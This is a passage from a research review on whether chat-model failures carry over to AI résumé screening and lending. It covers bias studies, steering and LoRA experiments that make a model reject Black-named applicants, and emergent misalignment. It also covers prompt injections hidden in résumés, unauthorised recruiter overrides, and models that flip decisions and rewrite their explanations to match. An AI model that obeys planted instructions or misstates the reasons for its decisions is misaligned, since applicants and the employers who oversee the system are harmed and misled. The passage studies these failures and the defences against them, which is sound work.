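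Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found that bias from pre-training carried over into models fine-tuned to summarise articles. In one test, they changed only the name in a French sprinter's biography, to Naoki Tsukahara, and the model wrote that he was born in Tokyo. A résumé screener that writes summaries for recruiters could make the same kind of mistake about an applicant's nationality.

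Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how strongly each model linked names to countries. Across 15 nationalities, the strength of the link correlated with the rate of these errors after fine-tuning, with coefficients of about 0.8 to 0.94. Training only a small add-on cut the error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, but the errors still fell mostly on Asian names.

The two results are compatible if earlier bias survives where the fine-tuning examples contain little information about it. Hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies contain a lot of information about gender and occupation, which can replace what the model had learned. News summaries give a model little evidence that a man with a Japanese name can be French. The studies also measured different things, since Steed and colleagues tested the effect of changing the earlier bias, while Ladhak and colleagues only correlated it with later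 errors. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect of deliberately reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning could also carry over to later tasks.

### Training by the model's developer

Developers do their own fine-tuning during post-training, before any employer gets the model. Bone and colleagues found that this changed the treatment of Black applicants substantially in only two of ten models. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, report a larger effect. They compared ten models before and after post-training on invented candidates for American jobs, with each candidate's race, gender and disability stated outright. These figures, calculated from the published changes, show how much more or less often the models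 chose otherwise identical candidates:

| Comparison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +3% | +13% |
| Black and white candidates | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | −3% | −8% |

Wang and colleagues describe these changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152%. But the models had barely responded to anything before post-training, which also multiplied the effect of every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. The effects of race and gender grew about fivefold, so they became only somewhat more important relative to qualifications. The effect of disability grew about 2.5 times, so it became less important relative to qualifications. A disabled applicant still loses more than before, but mainly because the finished models respond much more strongly to the whole profile.

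Before post-training, the models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, and post-training increased that lean. This complicates the suggestion by Gao and colleagues that post-training reversed the direction of bias.

Wang and colleagues suspect that developers' training data explains why disability fared worst. In the safety examples for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, disability came up slightly less often than race or gender. Examples that argued for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This explanation is plausible, but three groups are too few to establish it. Retraining the model with more examples about disability would test it directly.

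### Fine-tuning for loans and jobs

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning on real outcomes, using data on 30,000 credit customers, 6,172 criminal defendants and the incomes of 48,842 people. Fine-tuning on all the training data gave fairer results than putting a few examples in the prompt in 72.2% of comparisons. But it was never significantly fairer than conventional statistical models that included corrections for bias, and it predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

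Li and colleagues also found a reason to doubt earlier favorable results for prompting. Some studies had used test sets with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, unlike a lender's real applicants. Switching from realistic proportions to such balanced sets improved the fairness scores by 36% to 138%, even though the method was no better.

Other evidence is more limited. Azime and colleagues found larger gender gaps in finance-tuned models when the data was presented in certain ways, but the pattern varied by country and the test sets were small. In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to rewrite job advertisements so that a recommendation system would match them with more diverse candidates. They tested this method on a real hiring platform, but it changes who gets considered without changing how applicants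 are scored.

No one appears to have fine-tuned a current language model on an employer's past decisions and published matched-application audits of the model from before and after. The nearest commercial evidence comes from Eightfold, a hiring software company, which compared nine general models with Match Score, its own product trained on hiring data. Eightfold had an obvious interest in the result. The study's four authors all work there, Match Score is proprietary, and the test data came from the company's own bias audit.

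Anzenberg and colleagues tested models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, with names and other personal details removed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Match Score ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models. To compare racial groups, they divided the lowest group's rate of above-median scores by the highest group's, so 1 would mean equal rates. Match Score's ratio was 0.957, while the general models' ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. For gender, GPT-4o's ratio was 0.997, better than Match Score's 0.933.

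The racial figures don't show that the general models discriminated, because the candidates weren't matched and some groups may have been better qualified for the jobs they applied for. GPT-4o's low figure came from the difference between Asian candidates (76.6%) and Native American or Alaska Native candidates (59.3%). Black and white candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%.

The accuracy comparison defined success as reaching an interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when choosing candidates, the ratings helped produce the outcomes they were supposed to predict. Match Score also isn't a fine-tuned copy of any of the nine models, so the comparison can't show how much training on the task contributed.

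### Equal decisions with race still encoded

A model that treats groups equally may still hold the information it would need to discriminate. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, studied this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two applications in a pair got different answers in only 22 cases, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

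The researchers then averaged the differences between the two versions' activations in each layer. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Some of that growth probably reflects larger activations overall, because the difference was about 1% of the whole activation in both layers where they checked. But the activations clearly still carried the distinction between the two versions.

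Karvonen and Marks had removed such differences to reduce bias. Tripathy and Buckmann amplified them to find out whether they could change a decision:

new activation = old activation + strength × average difference

In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma approved 32 white-named applicants. Shifting the model's middle-layer activations for those applications towards the average for Black-named applicants, at a strength of 40, turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. The opposite shift, applied to Black-named applicants the model had rejected, turned far fewer rejections into approvals.

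Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a hidden bias with a direction. But part of it may arise because Gemma had rejected 69 of the 100 Black-named applicants, many of whom presumably had finances too weak for any change of name to help. The direction also doesn't hold across models. In Qwen2.5 14B, the push worked best on Black-named applications, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving usable answers before its decisions changed reliably.

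As a check, the researchers repeated the test with differences between two sets of white names and between two sets of Black names. These changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that race mattered and not just the change of name. But these differences were also much smaller, so the pushes were weaker. A push of equal size in a random direction would be a better control.

If the difference between the names is about 1% of the activation, a strength of 40 changes the activation by roughly 40%, which doesn't happen when the model processes an ordinary application. The experiment shows that race *can* change Gemma's decisions under extreme conditions. The evidence on normal use comes from the 1,500 pairs, which show no detectable effect of these names with this prompt.

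A different prompt could still bring the bias out. The researchers used a second model to search for instructions that would widen the racial gap without openly asking for discrimination. Across four runs, the most effective instructions from each run produced gaps of about 2 to 28 percentage points on new applicants. A lender wouldn't run such a search but might write a harmful instruction by accident.

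### An audit from inside the model

Looking inside a model may reveal a bias that a simple audit misses. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) removed explicit mentions of gender from 1,000 German loan profiles and found a direction in the model's activations that ran from masculine to feminine. For each profile, they shifted the activations along this direction in small steps and measured how steeply the model's prediction of bad credit rose or fell.

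They compared this internal test with two ordinary ones, which changed either the stated gender or the applicant's name. Negative numbers mean that the model was less likely to call women bad risks:

| Model | Internal test | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
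| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have missed most of Llama's bias and misjudged the direction of bias in Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance. For all four models, the internal test showed bias in the same direction as changing the names did, which is good evidence for the internal method.

The method did worse on a simulated criminal trial. For three general models, the internal test implied that a stronger signal that the defendant was Black would raise conviction rates. But those models convicted Black defendants slightly less often when dialect was the only cue, and 6 to 14 points less often when the prompt stated their race. For Saul-7B, a model adapted to law, two versions of the internal test gave effects of 19.7 and 4.6 points. An internal warning justifies more tests of actual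 decisions but can't replace them.

### A small add-on and its side effects

Tripathy and Buckmann also tested how little fine-tuning it takes to make a fair model discriminate. They added a LoRA correction to one table of weights in one of Gemma's 48 layers. The correction consisted of one column of 2,048 numbers and one row of 3,840, or 5,888 numbers in a model with 12 billion. They trained it on 500 pairs of applications, explicitly to reject Black-named applicants and leave decisions on white-named ones unchanged. In all three repeats, the model was consistently biased on 500 new pairs with different names, and the computing cost less than a dollar.

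Because the researchers chose that goal, the experiment doesn't show that training on ordinary loan records would have the same effect. It also doesn't prove that the hidden racial difference made the training easy, because an equally small add-on might learn just as quickly to reject everyone whose name begins with J. Even so, the experiment suggests that a lender can't rely on an audit of the original model to cover a version with an add-on, however small.

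Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Tripathy and Buckmann cite a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that a few training examples can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. In another case, researchers trained GPT-4o only to write insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies this effect in eight open models with thirteen sets of training data, and stresses that researchers must separate real misbehaviour from a general loss of ability.

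That distinction would matter in hiring, where a damaged model might choose a worse candidate because it was behaving as if malicious or because it had become bad at reading résumés. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) contains the closest existing test, a question in which a model must choose between two candidates, one clearly less qualified. Choosing the weaker candidate counts as obvious misalignment if the model gives no plausible reason, and as subtle misalignment if it does. But this is one short question in a general test. No one appears to have shown emergent misalignment in a working screening system, or checked whether training a model to screen applicants makes it behave worse elsewhere.

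### Fairness training that carries over

Good behaviour learned through fine-tuning on a chat-style test can also carry over to decisions. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), Hall, Subbiah and colleagues trained a small model to recognise biased reasoning. Four Llama models reasoned through 4,395 questions from BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini labelled about 255,000 of their reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels 75% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 88% of the time.

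The trained model then supervised decisions. For each person, a separate language model wrote 32 lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness model scored every step from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores for each line, giving r. The answers were then votes, each with a weight proportional to:

e^(r ÷ t)

A lower t gives fairness more influence. At t = 0.2, an answer with a fairness score of 0.93 counts about three times as much as one with a score of 0.70.

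In predictions of reoffending, this cut the gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. It also narrowed gender gaps by more than 20% in identifying people's occupations from their biographies. The fairness model had seen neither task in training, so material from a chat-style test was evidently useful for decisions. That doesn't mean a model's own BBQ score predicts how it will decide, and identifying someone's occupation is still quite different from choosing whom to interview.

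The fairness model also did not distinguish between mentioning a stereotype and using one. It gave a score of 0.744 to reasoning that mentioned a racial statistic but based the decision on other grounds, and 0.745 to reasoning that relied on race. It can score only what the decision model writes down, so it would probably not have flagged Claude's explanations for "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker", neither of which mentioned race.

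## Flattery, planted instructions and unreliable explanations

Audits of group bias often disagree because the direction of a gap can reverse from one task to the next. Other chat failures do not depend on an applicant's group. A model may agree with its user too readily, follow instructions in text it should only read, misstate its reasons, prefer machine-written text or make up facts. These failures also occur in screening, and most seem to carry over from chat more directly than group bias does.

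### Agreeing with the user

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for flattery in chat by measuring how often a model swaps a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews other tests, which measure how quickly a model gives way in a long argument or how far it supports a user's flattering view of themselves.

An applicant differs from a chat user because the model writes about her, not to her. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using seven models and 200 Reddit posts about personal disputes. The models commented on each post as a story about a third party, then replied to it as a message from the user. When they had criticised the narrator in the first version, they left that criticism out of the reply to the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet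 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, since only the third-party version asked for an evaluation. Still, a model that is too gentle with its users may criticise applicants openly, and in a screening system it is more likely to flatter the recruiter than the applicant.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared the two roles more directly. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw an argument for a different answer. In one version, the argument came as the user's objection. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the better one. The table shows how often the models abandoned an answer that had been correct:

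| Model | User's objection | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation than as judges. The models ranked fairly similarly in both roles (rank correlation 0.74, calculated from these figures). But a judge has no user to please, so the models that did badly in both roles may simply have been poor at telling good arguments from bad ones.

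The models also adopted the user's answer more often when the user stated it casually without giving reasons (84.5% of the time) than when the user made a full argument in a formal tone (56.1%). A recruiter's offhand remark might therefore influence a screening model more than a careful objection would.

### Requests from people without authority

The permissions experiment by Roy and colleagues tested a recruiter's influence in a screening system. A user with no right to make exceptions asked four models to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate. The researchers used 56 résumés, half of them with three required qualifications removed, and varied what the prompt said about permissions:

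| What the prompt contained | Unauthorised requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| The hiring rule only | 65% |
| A rule that no user may change the decision criteria | 6% |
| A list of which users may change them | 6% |
| Either of these permission rules, with the user's words marked | about 1% |

Software marks the user's words by replacing the spaces between them with a symbol, so the model can distinguish them from the rest of the prompt. The employer's system supplies the user's role, and a role typed into a request doesn't count. The models rarely accepted users' false claims to be administrators, and marking the user's words made this even rarer.

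A system could score perfectly on this test by refusing every exception, but it would also block legitimate ones. With both the list of permissions and the marking in place, three of the four models followed every authorised request. GPT-OSS-120B refused every unauthorised request, including those with a false claim of authority.

The 65% figure is weak evidence of flattery, because nothing in that version told the models that the user lacked authority. A chat assistant normally treats its user as the person in charge, and a screener that does the same will follow instructions from any recruiter. Flattery tests measure whether a model changes its opinion under pressure, so a model could pass them and still follow instructions from a recruiter who lacks authority.

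### Instructions inside the résumé

A chat assistant asked to summarise a web page may instead obey a command written on the page. In job screening, the command can be in the résumé, perhaps in text too small or pale for a person to notice. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that screening is unusually exposed to this because the applicant supplies the text. It treats all the ways of hiding a command as one problem, which is that the model treats the applicant's words as instructions.

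Roy and colleagues planted three kinds of instruction at the top, middle or end of résumés: demands for a particular result, claims that a manager had approved an exception, and attempts to lower the standard of evidence. To defend against them, they added a warning to the system's own instructions that a résumé is evidence and can never change the rules. In some versions, they also put clear boundaries around the résumé, replaced its spaces with a symbol or encoded the whole text.

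The headline fall in obedience to planted instructions, from about 96% to below 6%, can't apply to all four models, because only three of them followed such instructions often when they had no defence. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, and the warning and symbols together greatly reduced obedience in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed planted instructions with both defences in place. An employer who chose Nemotron because of the headline figure would have much less protection than expected.

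The planted instructions were also fixed in advance, while a real applicant could keep trying new ones. A stronger defence is to keep résumés away from the model that makes the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes designs in which another model, with fewer powers, reads the résumés and passes on what it finds. An applicant could still trick that model into overstating her experience, but she could not use her résumé to instruct the main model, for example to reject her rivals.

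### Reasons that don't match the decision

In conversation, a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. In screening, the stated reason may also contradict the résumé or the decision itself. Roy and colleagues looked for such contradictions by comparing each model's normal assessment with its assessment of the same résumé under an improper request or planted instruction. They analysed 2,191 comparisons in which the normal decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted:

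| Model | New problems in the reasons, decision reversed | New problems in the reasons, decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |

Every reversed decision came with faulty reasons, as expected, because a model that shortlists someone without a required qualification must either list it among her qualifications or contradict its own assessment. In one example, the model changed its verdict on the requirements from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to fit. A manager would have reason to suspect tampering only after checking the explanation against the résumé.

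When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases, or 0.4%. That is reassuring about these attacks, but it doesn't mean that the other 99.6% of explanations were correct, because an error already in the normal assessment, such as failing to notice a missing qualification, would not count as new. Reasons can also fit the résumé and still mislead, as Claude's did in Karvonen and Marks's audit by leaving out the influence of race.

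### A preference for machine-written text

When models grade chat answers, they often favour their own. A screener with the same habit would favour applicants who had used the same model to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this on 2,245 real résumés from before chat assistants were common. They had a model replace each résumé's opening summary, then asked the same model to choose between its version and the original. They measured:

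self-preference = share of pairs where the model chose its own text − share where it chose the other text

After the researchers adjusted for features of the writing, the five largest models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o had the top score, which is equivalent to choosing its own summary in 91% of pairs. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose summaries were written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries.

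Much of this self-preference seems to be a preference for machine writing in general. Before adjustment for quality, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 percentage points. When the researchers used human ratings to measure quality, no model significantly favoured itself over another model.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a similar conclusion from an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. A model's own text had an extra advantage of 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage of five points.

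Xu and colleagues' main test was also closer to a chat-style test than to real screening, since it gave the model two short summaries without a job description or the rest of the résumé. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored the letters from 1 to 10.

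When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most popular writer, scored 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest gain for any writer fell to 0.12 points. In that condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. The 0.22 is partly shared taste, because the nine evaluators together gave DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters an extra 0.10 points. For comparison, stronger and weaker candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

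Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. In the worst case, all 25 stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and all 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates then lost their places because of the writing model they used. About two more would have lost them even if everyone had used the same model. Real applicants would not be split between models this way, so the effect should usually be smaller.

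The simpler test would also mislead a buyer choosing between screeners. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most influenced by which model wrote the letter when it saw only letters, but the least influenced when it also saw the CV.

Style explains most of the preference. The evaluators favored letters that closely matched the wording of the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, letters that were easy to read. Once Pagan and colleagues accounted for features like these, knowing which model had written a letter added almost nothing to the explanation.

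Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the preference from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one brought GPT-4o's figure down to 30%. That sounds better than it is, because two voters who tossed coins would also have halved the preference:

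chance that the panel picks the main model's text = 0.25 + 0.5 × chance that the main model picks it

With GPT-4o's 91%, this gives about 70%, or a self-preference of 41%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more random decisions, which employers don't want from a screener.

### Invented facts

Models can credit candidates with qualifications missing from their résumés, as they did when Roy and colleagues deleted required ones. They can also overlook qualifications that are listed. In an example from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), almost all the models ignored an extra educational credential.

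Most of the detailed evidence on invention comes from rewriting résumés. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten fictional résumés for two jobs each:

| Method | Résumés with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Strict instructions to add nothing | 50.0% | 0.92 |
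| Ordinary prompt, then human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Newer model (Claude Fable 5), ordinary prompt | 90.0% | 4.65 |

Each job description also contained one requirement that the candidate did not meet. With the ordinary prompt, the model wrote in the résumé that the candidate met it 47% of the time. Takano, who was the human reviewer, removed every invented name but only about half of the new claims that sounded plausible.

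Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found the same problem with three models, which added between 2.48 and 5.36 detectable inventions per résumé. They had more success with instructions alone, which eliminated detectable inventions when a capable model was set to produce less random output. But their automatic checks looked for particular kinds of error and may have missed claims that Takano's method would have caught.

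These rates probably overstate the risk in screening, because a request for a better résumé invites embellishment, while a screener only has to report what is there. But a screener also reads the résumé next to a list of requirements, and Takano's model borrowed qualifications from the job description when it had both. An applicant may also have used a résumé-writing tool, in which case the screener could accurately report a qualification that the tool invented.

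Software can prevent some errors by copying text from the original document instead of having the model write it. In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025), the model reads a résumé and returns line numbers for long passages such as job descriptions, and ordinary code then copies those lines.

Invented content has already reached official records outside hiring. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Ada Lovelace Institute research on AI transcription tools, which 85 British local authorities use in social care. Some care records contained false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. The tools only take notes, but BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the researchers worry such errors could affect later decisions about care.

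### Why these failures carry over more directly

Group bias depends on what a model has learned about particular groups and which parts of that a task brings out, so changing the job, the cue or the form of the answer can reverse it. Following planted instructions and inventing facts depend more on how a model handles text in general. Chat assistants and screeners both receive rules, requests and outside material as one stream of text, and both must separate instructions from evidence. Marking outside text with symbols was a general defence before Roy and colleagues applied it to résumés. It worked with most of their models, which fits the idea that these failures have the same cause in both settings.

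The direction of these failures is also easier to predict. A planted instruction that works helps whoever planted it, whether on a web page or in a résumé. Flattery in chat is less useful for predicting failures in decisions about applicants, because the applicant is usually not the user, and a recruiter's improper order tests whether a model stays within its permissions more than whether it is honest.

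The evidence for transfer is still mostly indirect. No one appears to have tested how often the same models follow planted instructions both in chat and in a working screener, so we don't know whether the worst models in one setting are also the worst in the other. The severity of the problem also depends on the system around the model. A single permission rule removed most of the unauthorised exceptions, and Gringras found that scaffolds can greatly change how well a model resists flattery.

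An employer who sees a model obey a command on a web page should therefore expect it to obey one in a résumé until a test of the finished system shows otherwise. Good behaviour in ordinary chats is weaker evidence that the model will ignore such commands, because users seldom paste in text from someone who would gain by misleading it.

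## From a model's score to the person selected

Most audits of language models compare scores or yes-or-no answers. But an employer has a limited number of interviews and a housing programme has a limited number of homes, so software or staff must use the model's output to choose who gets one. The allocation gap is the difference between groups in who gets chosen. It can be large even when the groups' average scores are identical.

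Suppose ten people apply for four interviews, and a model gives them these scores:

- Group A: 6, 6, 6, 6, 1
- Group B: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5

Both groups average 5, so an audit of average scores finds no bias, yet all four interviews go to group A. A measure called the rank-biserial correlation does detect the difference. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other:

rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A scores higher − share in which B scores higher

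Pairing each member of A with each member of B gives 25 pairs. A's four high scorers each score above all five members of B, which accounts for 20 pairs, and A's low scorer scores below all five, which accounts for the other 5. The result is 20/25 − 5/25 = 0.6, where 0 would mean that neither group tends to rank higher.

The gap in interview rates also depends on the number of interviews. With nine, everyone in group B gets one and group A's lowest scorer doesn't, so the gap now favours B. The rank-biserial correlation is still 0.6, because it depends only on the scores. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people the employer will select.

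### Average scores and shortlists

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested how well different measures of bias predict the allocation gap. They gave ten open models résumés for four jobs, under names that suggested eight combinations of race and gender. They asked for a yes or no answer on whether each candidate was a good fit, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They then simulated 1,800 selection rounds, in each of which one candidate from each group competed for one to five places.

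In a second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories. The table shows how closely each measure of bias correlated with the allocation gap:

| Measure of bias | Résumé screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

A group's average score was a good predictor of selection for essays but nearly useless for résumés, probably because the scores were distributed differently. Essay grades were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while most résumés scored high and a few scored very low, as in group A above. A few very low scores pull down a group's average without affecting who comes first. The correlation for résumés stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 when the number of places increased from one to five.

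The average could also mislead an employer choosing between models, because it often ranked more biased models as fairer than less biased ones.

The rank-based measure had an advantage because it uses the same ranking of scores that decides who gets selected. Its success shows that it summarises an audit well, but not that it could forecast results for a different job or set of applicants. The average's failure is more informative because the average came from the same models, jobs and résumés as the selections it failed to predict, whereas a general chat test has only the model in common with them.

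However, the models are old (the newest is Llama 3, from 2024), and the smallest has only 1.1 billion parameters. No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on current models, but two studies from 2026 test related questions on newer ones.

In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, the 41 résumés for each job listed the same qualifications, so they should have tied for the top score. Across all the models, the average demographic group had a résumé among the top scorers in only about 30% of jobs. The best- and worst-treated groups differed by only about 6 percentage points. An employer who interviewed just the top scorers would therefore reject many people over irrelevant details, and a comparison of groups would miss most of the problem.

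*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which one model summarises a résumé and another scores the summary. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés under eight kinds of name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. In one pair of summaries, Llama described an applicant for chief executive as having "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed "staff management" under a Black man's.

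Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10. If k of the eight versions of an application reach the pass mark, the share of name pairs that get different decisions is:

flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

An application that passes under four names and fails under the other four has a flip rate of 57%. These are the average rates at a pass mark of 6, with summaries by Gemma, one of the four models:

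| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessing sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumé, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the assessing sentence, those differences disappeared, but changing the name on an application reversed the decision more often. Comparing only group averages would make this look like an improvement.

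Much of the instability was probably random. The researchers also had the models write each summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, keeping the same name did too. Employers could check for this instability cheaply by running each application twice and sending the unstable ones to a person, though this would not catch a model that was consistently unfair.

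### Whether people correct the model

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendation before the final decision. In one survey that the University of Washington cites, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Whether the review protects applicants depends on how often reviewers disagree with the software.

Researchers at the university tested this in 2025 with 528 people recruited online. Each participant saw five candidates for a job and chose three to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one race. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves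 and based the moderate bias on rates they had measured in real models.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, they favoured whichever group the system favoured. With severely biased advice, their choices still matched the recommendations about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. In its account, the university doesn't say how long this modest reduction lasted.

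The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow bad advice. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation. A professional who had to work with the new employee might resist a recommendation to reject someone clearly better. But real candidates near a cutoff are often about equally good, and that is also where a name is most likely to change a model's answer.

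Human review can also make decisions worse. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that hires tended to leave sooner when managers had made exceptions to test-based recommendations. So reviewers who often disagree with the software aren't necessarily overseeing it well. An employer can learn more by checking which recommendations the reviewers changed and what happened to the people hired.

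### When a model interviews and a person decides

A conversational model can also take part in hiring without scoring applicants. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026) describes a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or to a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test and made the hiring decision.

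Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by people, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. About 80% of applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than people.

(The article adds that, among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. That doesn't fit the other figures. If 18% more people started and 17% more were still there after a month, the share who stayed was about the same.)

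The AI seems to have helped by getting better information out of applicants, who gave more relevant answers and used fewer filler words. Conversational skill carried over to hiring in this case because the model's job was to hold a conversation. The result is weak evidence of how well or how fairly the same model would score a transcript. Applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination half as often, but a survey of perceptions can't establish whether equally able men and women were equally likely to get offers.

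### Four million real applications

Real selections are much harder to study than simulated ones, because employers and software companies rarely share their data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a hiring software company, of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants assessed with the pymetrics tool played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, the company trained a conventional model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. The tool recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. Because the tool was not a language model, the study can't show how often language models discriminate, but it shows how the same selections can look fair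 or unfair depending on how an auditor groups them.

The researchers looked for adverse impact, a selection rate for one group low enough to raise a legal question of discrimination. The usual American measure is:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign under American regulators' four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. Across all jobs, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passed.

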